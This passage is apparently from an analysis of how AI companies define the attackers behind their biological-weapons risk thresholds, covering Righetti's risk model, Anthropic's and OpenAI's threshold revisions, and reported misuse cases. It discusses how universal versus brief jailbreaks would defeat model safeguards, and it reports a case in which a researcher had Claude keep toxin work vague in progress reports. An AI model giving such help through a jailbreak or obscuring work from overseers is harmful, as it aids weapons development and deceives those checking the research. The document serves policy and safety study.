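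Most of the few graduates who would succeed without a model are among the most persistent. Based on the survey's median answers, people who would spend at least a year on the project account for 63% of the graduates' overall chance of success, and those who would spend at least six months account for 85%. Anthropic's limit of one year therefore excludes some of the people most likely to succeed without a model. A model that worked quickly would matter most for the much larger number who would otherwise give up. Righetti argues that a model would have to bring novices to success within three to six months to make a large difference overall.

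### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti splits the three terms of the basic risk formula (attempts *N*, chance of success *P* and harm *h*) into six factors, which can be grouped like this:

expected deaths per year = (*A* × *R*) × (*L* × *O* × *E*) × *D*

*A* is the number of people in a group and *R* is the share who try in a given year, and together they give *N*. *L* is the chance of success in the laboratory, *O* is the chance of success at everything outside it, such as avoiding the police, and *E* is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. These three give *P*. *D*, the number of deaths in such an epidemic, corresponds to *h*.

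In his main scenario, a randomised trial has shown that a model enables an extra ten in every hundred STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory within three months. The model also helps them draw up attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. Active Site's trial did not show a gain close to this size, so the scenario describes a possible future model.

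The table uses his rounded inputs. Where there are two numbers, the first is without AI and the second is with AI. The last column is the product of the others.

| Group | People (*A*) | Attempts per million people per year (*R*) | Laboratory success (*L*) | Success outside it (*O*) | Successful releases per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD biologists | 150,000 | 0.3 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 6.0 → 12.1 |
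| STEM graduates | 20 million | 0.03 → 0.06 | 1% → 11% | 33% | 2.0 → 43.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.7 → 13.2 |
| Total | | | | | 8.7 → 68.8 |

Without AI, the 20 million STEM graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, at a rate of 0.03 per million people. If 1% of attempts succeed in the laboratory and 33% of those lead to a successful release, there would be about two successful releases in a thousand years. With AI, there would be 1.2 attempts a year and 11% would succeed in the laboratory, raising the total to about 44 successful releases in a thousand years.

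Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20% and the deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million. With the totals in the table, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.17% to 1.4%, and expected deaths rise from about 4,300 to 34,000 a year. His published results are lower, rising from 0.15% to 1.0% and from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year. The table rounds his inputs, and he uses a range for each one instead of a single value.

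The run supports Anthropic's choice to focus on people with basic technical backgrounds. Without AI, the PhD biologists account for about 70% of the successful releases, although STEM graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, the graduates account for 63%. An AI model that raised everyone's skill would shift most of the risk from a small group of specialists to a very large group of people with ordinary degrees.

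The graduates' figure rises 22-fold because their laboratory success rises 11-fold and their attempt rate doubles. A laboratory trial could measure the rise in success, but no trial of paid volunteers can show whether a model would tempt more people to try.

Even the part a trial can measure may not transfer directly to attackers. Trial participants have a schedule and a wage to keep them going, while only about a third of the attackers who work for a month would still be working after three months. A ten-point gain in a trial could therefore mean a smaller gain among real attackers, unless the AI model also kept them from giving up.

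Six subject specialists and five forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is close to Righetti's result. Agreement among eleven people who had read the same analysis is only modest support, and the ranges are very wide. Righetti's own range for the scenario with AI is 0.15% to 13% a year.

Righetti rates the evidence as good for only two of the six factors, the number of people and the deaths in an epidemic. He rates it as poor for laboratory success, the attempt rate and the chance that a release spreads. A phrase about educational background mainly determines the number of people, for which the evidence is already good. Replacing "basic technical backgrounds" with an exact list of degrees would make the count more precise but barely narrow the final range.

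The estimate is still useful for deciding on safeguards. Righetti equates the added risk to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or $100 billion, and concludes that this risk would probably justify some targeted protections. Someone who disagrees can say which number they would change.

### What a slow project means for safeguards

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cites Righetti's work as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack, but it does no multiplication of its own. It describes its models' contribution to the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's assumptions about the attacker matter most when it decides which safeguard failures to worry about.

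Anthropic expects the biological work to take months. It thinks non-experts would probably need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of questions over weeks or months. It is therefore most concerned about jailbreaks that work on almost any question in the field without making the answers worse. It considers a failure less serious if it is brief or degrades the model's answers, because someone relying on it would struggle to get good guidance for a whole project.

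The same safeguards could be much weaker against an attacker who needs a single conversation than against one who needs repeated help. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic expected that a serious, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If it were one day in ten, a novice who needs advice whenever something goes wrong would find the safeguards working nine times out of ten. An attacker who needs only one conversation would have about 36 suitable days a year.

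As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in at least the previous six months. Outside researchers had found some privately, through Anthropic's bug bounty programme and other testing. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped.

This reasoning depends on non-experts needing months of help, and Anthropic isn't confident that they do. It considers the possibility that someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. Anthropic expects its safeguards to reduce the risk in that case too, since they are meant to block even brief help, but it is less confident in them.

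Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic cites uncertainty about attackers' "characteristics and skill levels" as one reason test results are hard to translate into real danger. A more skilled attacker would probably need fewer answers, could spot the bad ones, and might benefit from a failure that Anthropic considers minor because it is brief. If Anthropic has misjudged who the attackers are, it may also have ranked the failures in the wrong order.

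### Writing the attacker down first

Nuclear security makes these assumptions more formally, in a "design basis threat", a written description of the attackers that a nuclear site's defences must be able to stop. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rules describe well-trained and dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or die. They may have an insider's help, vehicles and explosives, and may also use a cyberattack. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret, but the people who design the defences know them. Teams playing the attackers then stage mock assaults to test whether the guards can stop them.

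A design basis threat describes the attackers before the defences are designed, so a site's operator can't decide after a failed exercise that the attackers were unrealistically strong. The operator also doesn't have to estimate how often such people will attack. This attempt rate is among the weakest inputs in Righetti's formula. The disadvantage is that a design basis threat can't be used to judge whether the defences are worth their cost, whereas Righetti's method at least offers a way to estimate this.

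In 2024, Anthropic specified which groups its stronger security standard, ASL-3, had to protect against, though only for theft of its models. They included hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources because, it said, further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to those groups' ability to do harm. Such a list needs revision once a model becomes useful to sophisticated attackers.

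The matching standard for misuse required safeguards to hold against attackers with "realistic access levels and resources". It had no list of attackers, so the people testing the safeguards had to decide what was realistic. The table compares the 2024 policy with two later descriptions of roughly the same attacker.

| Attribute | Anthropic, 2024 appendix | Anthropic, February 2026 | Righetti, non-expert |
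|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Basic STEM background | Basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | At most an undergraduate degree |
| Money | Funding, no sum | "Relatively modest resources" | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Equipment | Blank | Blank | A basic setup at home |
| Time | Up to one year | Months | At least one month, with fewer people at each longer duration |
| Team size | Individuals or groups | Individuals or small groups | One to five people |
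| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | The public internet at present | Other existing tools |

Righetti's description is the closest to a design basis threat. Someone could recruit three graduates, give them $50,000 and a spare room, and set them a harmless project of similar difficulty.

The comparison with nuclear sites is limited because guards can see how many people are at the fence and what they are carrying, while an AI company sees accounts and conversations, which rarely reveal whether a user has a degree or how much money they have. A useful description of an AI attacker would therefore also have to cover how the person uses the model, including how many questions they ask, over how many weeks, and how skillfully. Anthropic's assumption about dozens of questions is a first step, since the company can compare it with real conversations.

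A government sets the design basis threat for nuclear operators, while AI companies decide for themselves which attackers to plan for. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls this an uncomfortable position for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), he objects that they make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A more practical reason for governments to write at least part of the threat description is that they have better intelligence about attackers.

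### Trained scientists in the 2026 cases

Real misuse offers some evidence about whether the novice is the right attacker to plan for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involved working scientists:

- A platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. One request concerned a grant application for research at a military institute.
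- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to its weakest models.
- A user of another service had Claude draft a complete grant application for work on a group of viruses in about an hour.
- A researcher with state support designed molecules based on animal venoms.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to be vague about them in progress reports.

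None of these people resembles the graduate in CB-1. They already had training in relevant fields, and several had institutional backing or state funding. They wanted help with research plans, computer-based design and paperwork, which is quite different from patient instruction in basic laboratory skills.

The hour spent on the grant application is hard to reconcile with the assumption of months of guidance. A specialist can get a finished piece of work from one session because they already know what to ask for and what to do with it. The case suggests that a ranking of safeguard failures designed around novices may rank brief failures too low when the user is an expert. It doesn't show that an hour of help is dangerous, since writing a grant application is very different from building a weapon.

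Intent is also hard to fit into the formula. Anthropic doesn't claim the scientists meant any harm, and according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. It compares their position with that of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. Righetti's attempt rate counts only people whose own goal is to make a weapon, so it would have left out most of the Biopreparat staff, even though they helped to build weapons.

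Five cases can't show that novices are rare among people who misuse models. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. A beginner who asked an obviously dangerous question, got a refusal and gave up would make a poor case study. Anthropic also observes that users who openly state their malice are often unsophisticated, so the easiest cases to block may be the least interesting to publish.

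The cases do show that planning mainly for novices left a gap. Anthropic says the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop content that might help novices recreate known weapons, because tests showed those models were far from able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer say that of its current models, so it has launched recent ones, notably Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on a wide range of biological research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

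These restrictions affect many more legitimate scientists, because a virologist's ordinary work can look much like the work Anthropic wants to block. For the military institute, the concern was both the content of the request and where the research would take place. A filter that examines one question at a time could easily miss the location.

One response is to vet scientists and exempt them from some restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users. If they attempted attacks at the rate Righetti assumes for PhD biologists, 0.3 per million a year, the whole group would make about one attempt every 330 years. If his rate is roughly right, this is reassuring about lone attackers, but it is little help in judging the risk from a state programme, whose scientists may pass every check because they have no wish to harm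 anyone.

The cyber cases in the same report fit the novice assumption better. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker, several separate criminals and a state spy, each of whom sustained campaigns against many victims. It says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier.

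## How far does a threshold move when its actor is redefined?

AI companies write their own descriptions of attackers and can change them. Anthropic has described the actor in its upper weapons threshold in three ways since March 2025, and OpenAI has reworded its description of a novice once.

Redefining the actor can move a threshold in either direction. Suppose a company replaces "a biology graduate" with "an experienced virologist". If the threshold depends on whether that person can make a weapon with the model, it becomes easier to cross, because the virologist needs less from the model. If it depends on how much the model adds, it may become harder to cross, because the virologist could already do more without it. Both companies changed other parts of their thresholds at the same time, so the effect of redefining the actor is hard to isolate.

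### Three versions in fourteen months

The threshold now called CB-2 began in March 2025 as CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The table compares three versions of the threshold. The first is from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept the March text. The second is from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The third dates from May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) left it unchanged in July.

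| | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | State programmes | Threat actors, with teams as an example | A team |
| Skill | Relevant expert teams | Backing from experts | Support from recent PhDs, as an example, but no world-leading specialist |
| Resources | Moderate | Moderate | "Well-resourced", with millions of dollars as an example |
| Help from the model | Substantial uplift | Significant help | Replaces the missing specialist |
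| Task | Developing weapons | Making or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | Everything from design to deployment |
| Weapons | All four CBRN types | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Harm | Blank | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Blank | Blank | Best AI models of 2023, as an example |

A revision in February 2026 removed the word "state" from the threshold's description of its actor. The description then also fitted a private group with a generous backer and a few scientists. This made the threshold easier to cross, because a model could help such a group a great deal while adding little to a government programme that already had laboratories and staff.

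Other changes made the threshold harder to cross. The damage now had to go far beyond that of a pandemic that killed millions of people, and the model had to help with deployment as well as development. Anthropic also dropped its examples of sufficient help, including "substantially accelerating existing processes". Under the 2025 wording, a model that halved the time a state programme needed to make a familiar weapon could have crossed the threshold. The same model would probably not have crossed the 2026 threshold, which appeared under a heading limited to novel weapons.

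The February version was therefore easier to cross for a model that mainly helped small teams with new weapons and harder for one that mainly sped up governments' work.

Crossing the threshold also came to commit Anthropic to less. In 2025, the company expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, a planned set of safeguards stricter than the ASL-3 protections it was about to introduce. In 2026, its own plan was to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommended stricter measures for the whole industry, probably including security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, but said it couldn't commit to following them alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

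### From helping a team to replacing a specialist

The May 2026 revision made the imagined team richer and changed three other things, two of which made the threshold easier to cross. The required harm fell from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it, and the comparison with 2023 meant that a model's help would count even if rival models already offered the same.

The third change, to the kind of help, made the threshold harder to meet. The February wording required a model to help significantly, as a good spreadsheet helps an accountant. The May wording requires it to replace a specialist, as software would if it could do the accountant's job. The team must also be able to complete the whole project with the model, so one that replaced a specialist in design but left the team stuck on production would fall short.

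Three imaginary models show how much depends on the version.

| Imaginary model | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the time a state programme needs for a new weapon far worse than COVID-19, but replaces nobody | Crosses | Probably crosses | Doesn't cross |
| Replaces a world-leading specialist for a private team making a new weapon about as bad as COVID-19 | Unclear, because no state is involved | Doesn't cross | Crosses |
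| Greatly improves a private team's chances with a new weapon far worse than COVID-19, but only if the team has its own leading specialist | Unclear, because no state is involved | Crosses | Doesn't cross |

The second model crosses only the May threshold, so that version isn't harder to cross in every case. But a model that can replace a leading specialist would usually also be useful to teams with more destructive plans, and would then cross the February threshold too. The first and third models look more like what companies are building now, because AI tends to speed up skilled people before it can replace them.

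### Would Mythos 5 have crossed the old line?

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, within weeks of the revision, and concluded that the model was below the CB-2 threshold but near it. It called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 probably can't substitute for most kinds of world-class expertise, but it "can likely accelerate" well-funded expert teams' work on new biological weapons and make those teams materially more likely to succeed.

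The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold was that two teams of generalists outscored every team of specialists in the exercise. Several experts who tested the model also said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. In another test, models predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. When Anthropic gave them training data that could mislead them, earlier models did worse, but Mythos 5 stayed accurate. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

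The main evidence that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold was its weakness in originality and strategy. It was good at recombining published ideas but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes went ahead with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's designs in a laboratory. Anthropic gave less weight to high test scores because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than in well-defined tests.

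These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that Mythos 5 could replace a leading scientist, who is valuable largely for having new ideas and rejecting bad ones. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could help a team that already has such a scientist, because the scientist can reject the model's bad ideas and the team can still save time on other work.

Under the February wording, the verdict could easily have been different, because it is hard to see how a model could materially increase a team's chances of success without significantly helping it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an even closer match to that wording in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said there that its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but didn't meet the rewritten threshold.

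Mythos 5 probably crossed the February threshold, but Anthropic hedged both statements, with "likely" in June and "may" in August. The threshold also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic didn't say in its statement about expert teams how destructive their weapon would be. Someone who thought Mythos 5 helped only with less destructive weapons could reasonably conclude that it didn't cross the threshold.

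The 2025 wording leads to a similar answer for a different reason. Its examples included speeding up existing work, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably do that for expert teams. Its actor was a state programme, which might already have most of what the model offers, but Anthropic's testers reported that the model saved time even for specialists.

The burden of proof has also changed. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic would have had trouble showing this for a model "near the border", even if the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold.

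### What the verdict changed in practice

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with the restrictions on biological research described earlier, and began a programme to give vetted scientists access to the full version. These measures are close to its plan for a model that does reach CB-2, which is to extend its existing protections to more uses.

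The largest remaining difference is security. Anthropic admits that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. It didn't think states were prioritising such attempts. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have made this weakness harder to accept, because the recommended response to CB-2 includes security against roughly that kind of attacker. But the finding wouldn't have forced Anthropic to fix the weakness, since these are the recommendations the company declined to adopt unilaterally.

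*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that Anthropic added protections before it considered CB-2 crossed. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines, with warning levels between them based on which obstacles a model has reduced. The proposal would suit a model like Mythos 5, which seems to remove some of a team's obstacles but not others. It would also make the exact wording of CB-2 less important, because a company would have to respond to partial help even if the model could not replace anyone.

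Verdicts on later models have followed the same pattern. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and described Opus 5, released in July, as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In August it disclosed an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Model 2 hadn't been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, and the company had no plans to release it.

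### A clarification or a higher bar?

In its list of policy changes, Anthropic says that it revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, published two days after the revision took effect, Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what the earlier threshold meant. It adds that its past arguments that a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also show that the model hadn't crossed the new one.

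That assurance would hold even if the revision had raised the threshold, because a model that falls below a lower threshold also falls below a higher one. To show that the revision was only a clarification, Anthropic would also have to show that any model below the new threshold must be below the old one, which seems doubtful for a model like Mythos 5.

There is still a good case for calling the change a clarification. In April, under the old wording, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. A team would want those abilities from a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's staff apparently already judged the threshold by whether a model could replace such a specialist, and the new text describes that practice better than "significantly help" did.

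The old wording was also so vague that it was nearly useless for separating ordinary scientific tools from exceptionally dangerous ones. An expert team would get significant help from a good search engine, a statistics package or an assistant who reads papers quickly. If all of these counted, any model useful to biologists might cross the threshold. The new text adds a baseline and examples of money and training, and it describes a kind of help that a company can test by comparing generalists with specialists.

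Outside reviewers have mostly been unconvinced. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and says "clarification" isn't a good description of the change. "Strictly" goes too far, because the required harm fell, but he is right about the change that matters most for current models.

Mowshowitz also disputes the threat model behind the new text. He thinks the lack of a world-leading specialist is only one of many barriers that together make an attack difficult, and that a well-funded state might have a chance with a group of second-tier virologists. If he is right, a model could make an attack much more likely by lowering several of the other barriers a little, without replacing anyone. He also doubts that the model has to help with every stage. He accepts that there are reasons for the new position and objects more to how Anthropic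 presented it.

The history of weapons programmes gives him some support. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had several problems, each probably enough to stop it, and a missing specialist was only one. But this history also supports Anthropic, since a model that eased only a few of those problems wouldn't make such a group succeed.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on LessWrong, also concludes that the revision raised the threshold. It points out that a model that falls short of the new threshold may still have reached the old one. It also criticises Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered the model weaker than Mythos Preview, so it ran automated tests but no trials with people. The first verdict under the new wording therefore relied on a comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged under the old wording, even though Opus 4.8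 had outscored it on parts of two biological tests.

Neither reviewer shows that Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to say so openly if a model ever crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and he believed Opus 4.8 hadn't. He reached a different conclusion about the next model, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that "the real CB-2", meaning the danger that motivated the policy, had probably already arrived, even if the technical definition hadn't been met.

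Anthropic rewrote the threshold shortly before releasing a model that came close to it. The timing looks suspicious, but this is also when a company is most likely to notice that its wording is unclear, because nobody needs to decide what "significantly help" means while models are obviously incapable of it. The public documents don't show whether the change was an honest correction or a convenient one.

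The effect of the new text is easier to judge than the motive for it. The text is more precise, and it also requires more from a model that works alongside experts. This stricter requirement probably determined the verdict on Mythos 5.

### OpenAI drops the biology course

OpenAI made a less obvious change. Its December 2023 beta framework had a High level for models that could enable "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the wording to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and gave no example.

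The course set a very low minimum, which a history student who took one term of biology to meet a science requirement would have met. The new text doesn't exclude her, though "technical background" is a less natural description of her. A laboratory technician who never went to university fits the new wording easily but may not have fitted the old example. The definition seems to have shifted from classroom teaching towards general preparation, without specifying how much preparation is enough.

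The word "anyone" makes it hard to tell which way the threshold moved. If a model has to help everybody in the tier, removing the history student makes the threshold easier to cross, because the least prepared member now knows more. If it only has to help somebody in the tier, removing her hardly matters, because both versions of the tier include biology graduates.

Besides redefining the novice, OpenAI changed which cases its levels cover and where it places them. The beta framework had a Medium level for models that gave existing experts better help with known threats, and OpenAI put its o1-preview model at that level in September 2024. The 2025 version removed the Medium level, which explains why OpenAI's main framework no longer clearly covers a skilled team making a known weapon. In the beta, a model reached High if it helped an expert develop any novel threat, whereas the 2025 version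 covers only highly dangerous novel threats and places them at Critical. A model that enabled anyone, even without training, to create a known threat would have reached Critical in the beta, a higher level than it would reach now.

The 2023 framework therefore described help for complete beginners, people with basic training and experts. Since 2025, OpenAI has used only the novice and the expert, and its High threshold refers only to the novice. The threshold clearly became harder to reach for a model that helps an expert with a novel but less dangerous weapon.

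### One course, any STEM degree or laboratory practice

Anthropic has kept the phrase "basic technical backgrounds" in its lower threshold, CB-1, throughout these revisions, but people can read it in different ways. The basic risk estimate, which multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm, shows how much the reading matters. Consider three readings:

- one relevant university course, as in OpenAI's old example
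- any STEM degree, as in Anthropic's example
- a biology degree with laboratory practice beyond the standard teaching classes

American universities award about 2 million bachelor's degrees a year, according to the US National Center for Education Statistics. About 130,000 of these are in biological and biomedical sciences. Righetti puts the number of STEM degrees at 435,000.

No official count covers the other two groups, so this example assumes that half of all graduates took a relevant course and that half of biology graduates had real laboratory practice. It then uses Righetti's method to convert the annual number of US graduates into the number of people worldwide who could afford the equipment.

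| Reading | US graduates a year | People worldwide | Laboratory success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant course | 1,000,000 | 50 million | 0.5% |
| Any STEM degree | 435,000 | 20 million | 1% |
| Biology degree with laboratory practice | 65,000 | 3 million | 4% |

Righetti estimated the 1% success rate for STEM graduates. The other two rates are assumptions, chosen to be consistent with his estimate. The groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added together.

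The broadest reading covers about 17 times as many people as the narrowest, but their average chance of success is one-eighth as high, because most of the added people would be very unlikely to succeed without a model. The 3 million biologists with laboratory practice make up only 15% of the STEM group, but on these assumptions they would account for 60% of the successes if everyone in the group tried, so an average for "STEM graduates" mostly reflects this minority.

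The number of successful releases a model adds depends on how it helps. In the first case below, it raises everyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, as in Righetti's main scenario. In the second, it triples everyone's existing chance. Both cases use his other figures for STEM graduates, including the doubling of attempts. The numbers are successful releases per 1,000 years.

| Reading | Without AI | Ten points added | Chance tripled |
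|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant course | 2.5 | 104 | 15 |
| Any STEM degree | 2.0 | 44 | 12 |
| Biology degree with laboratory practice | 1.2 | 8 | 7 |

If the model adds the same ten points for everyone, expected deaths rise by about 51,000 a year on the broadest reading and 3,600 on the narrowest, using Righetti's figures for how often a release spreads and how many people it kills. If the model multiplies existing skill instead, the increases are about 6,200 and 3,000, so the choice of reading changes the result about twofold rather than fourteenfold.

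Which case is more realistic depends partly on the dispute about tacit skill. A company should worry about the broad group if a model can put into words most of what beginners lack, but the narrow group will account for much of the danger if beginners mostly lack practice. Active Site's trial was too small to settle the dispute.

The broadest reading gives the largest risk, but it can also give the most reassuring test result. Suppose a company defines "significantly help" as raising the average success rate by at least five percentage points. A model that triples everyone's chance of success adds one point for people with one course, two for STEM graduates and eight for biologists with laboratory practice. The model crosses the threshold only on the narrowest reading, even though that reading covers the fewest added deaths.

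A company that tested its model on people who had taken a single biology course could therefore correctly report that the model gave novices very little help. The model would still add more expected deaths from attacks by people like them than from attacks by trained biologists, whom it helped much more, because the small average gain applies to 50 million people and the large one to only 3 million. A threshold based only on average uplift doesn't account for the size of each group.

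These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only a quarter of graduates took a relevant course, the broadest group and its risk would both be half as large. The example also assumes that everyone tries equally often, but Righetti thinks that PhD biologists try ten times as often as STEM graduates. If biologists with laboratory practice fell in between, at about three times the STEM rate, their risk would roughly triple. With ten points added for everyone, the gap between the broadest and narrowest readings would then shrink from about fourteenfold to about fivefold.

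Even the largest of these gaps is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. In the scenario with AI, Righetti's range for the annual chance of an epidemic spans a factor of almost 90. The wording changes which potential attackers a company counts when it decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, but not how many there are or what they can do.
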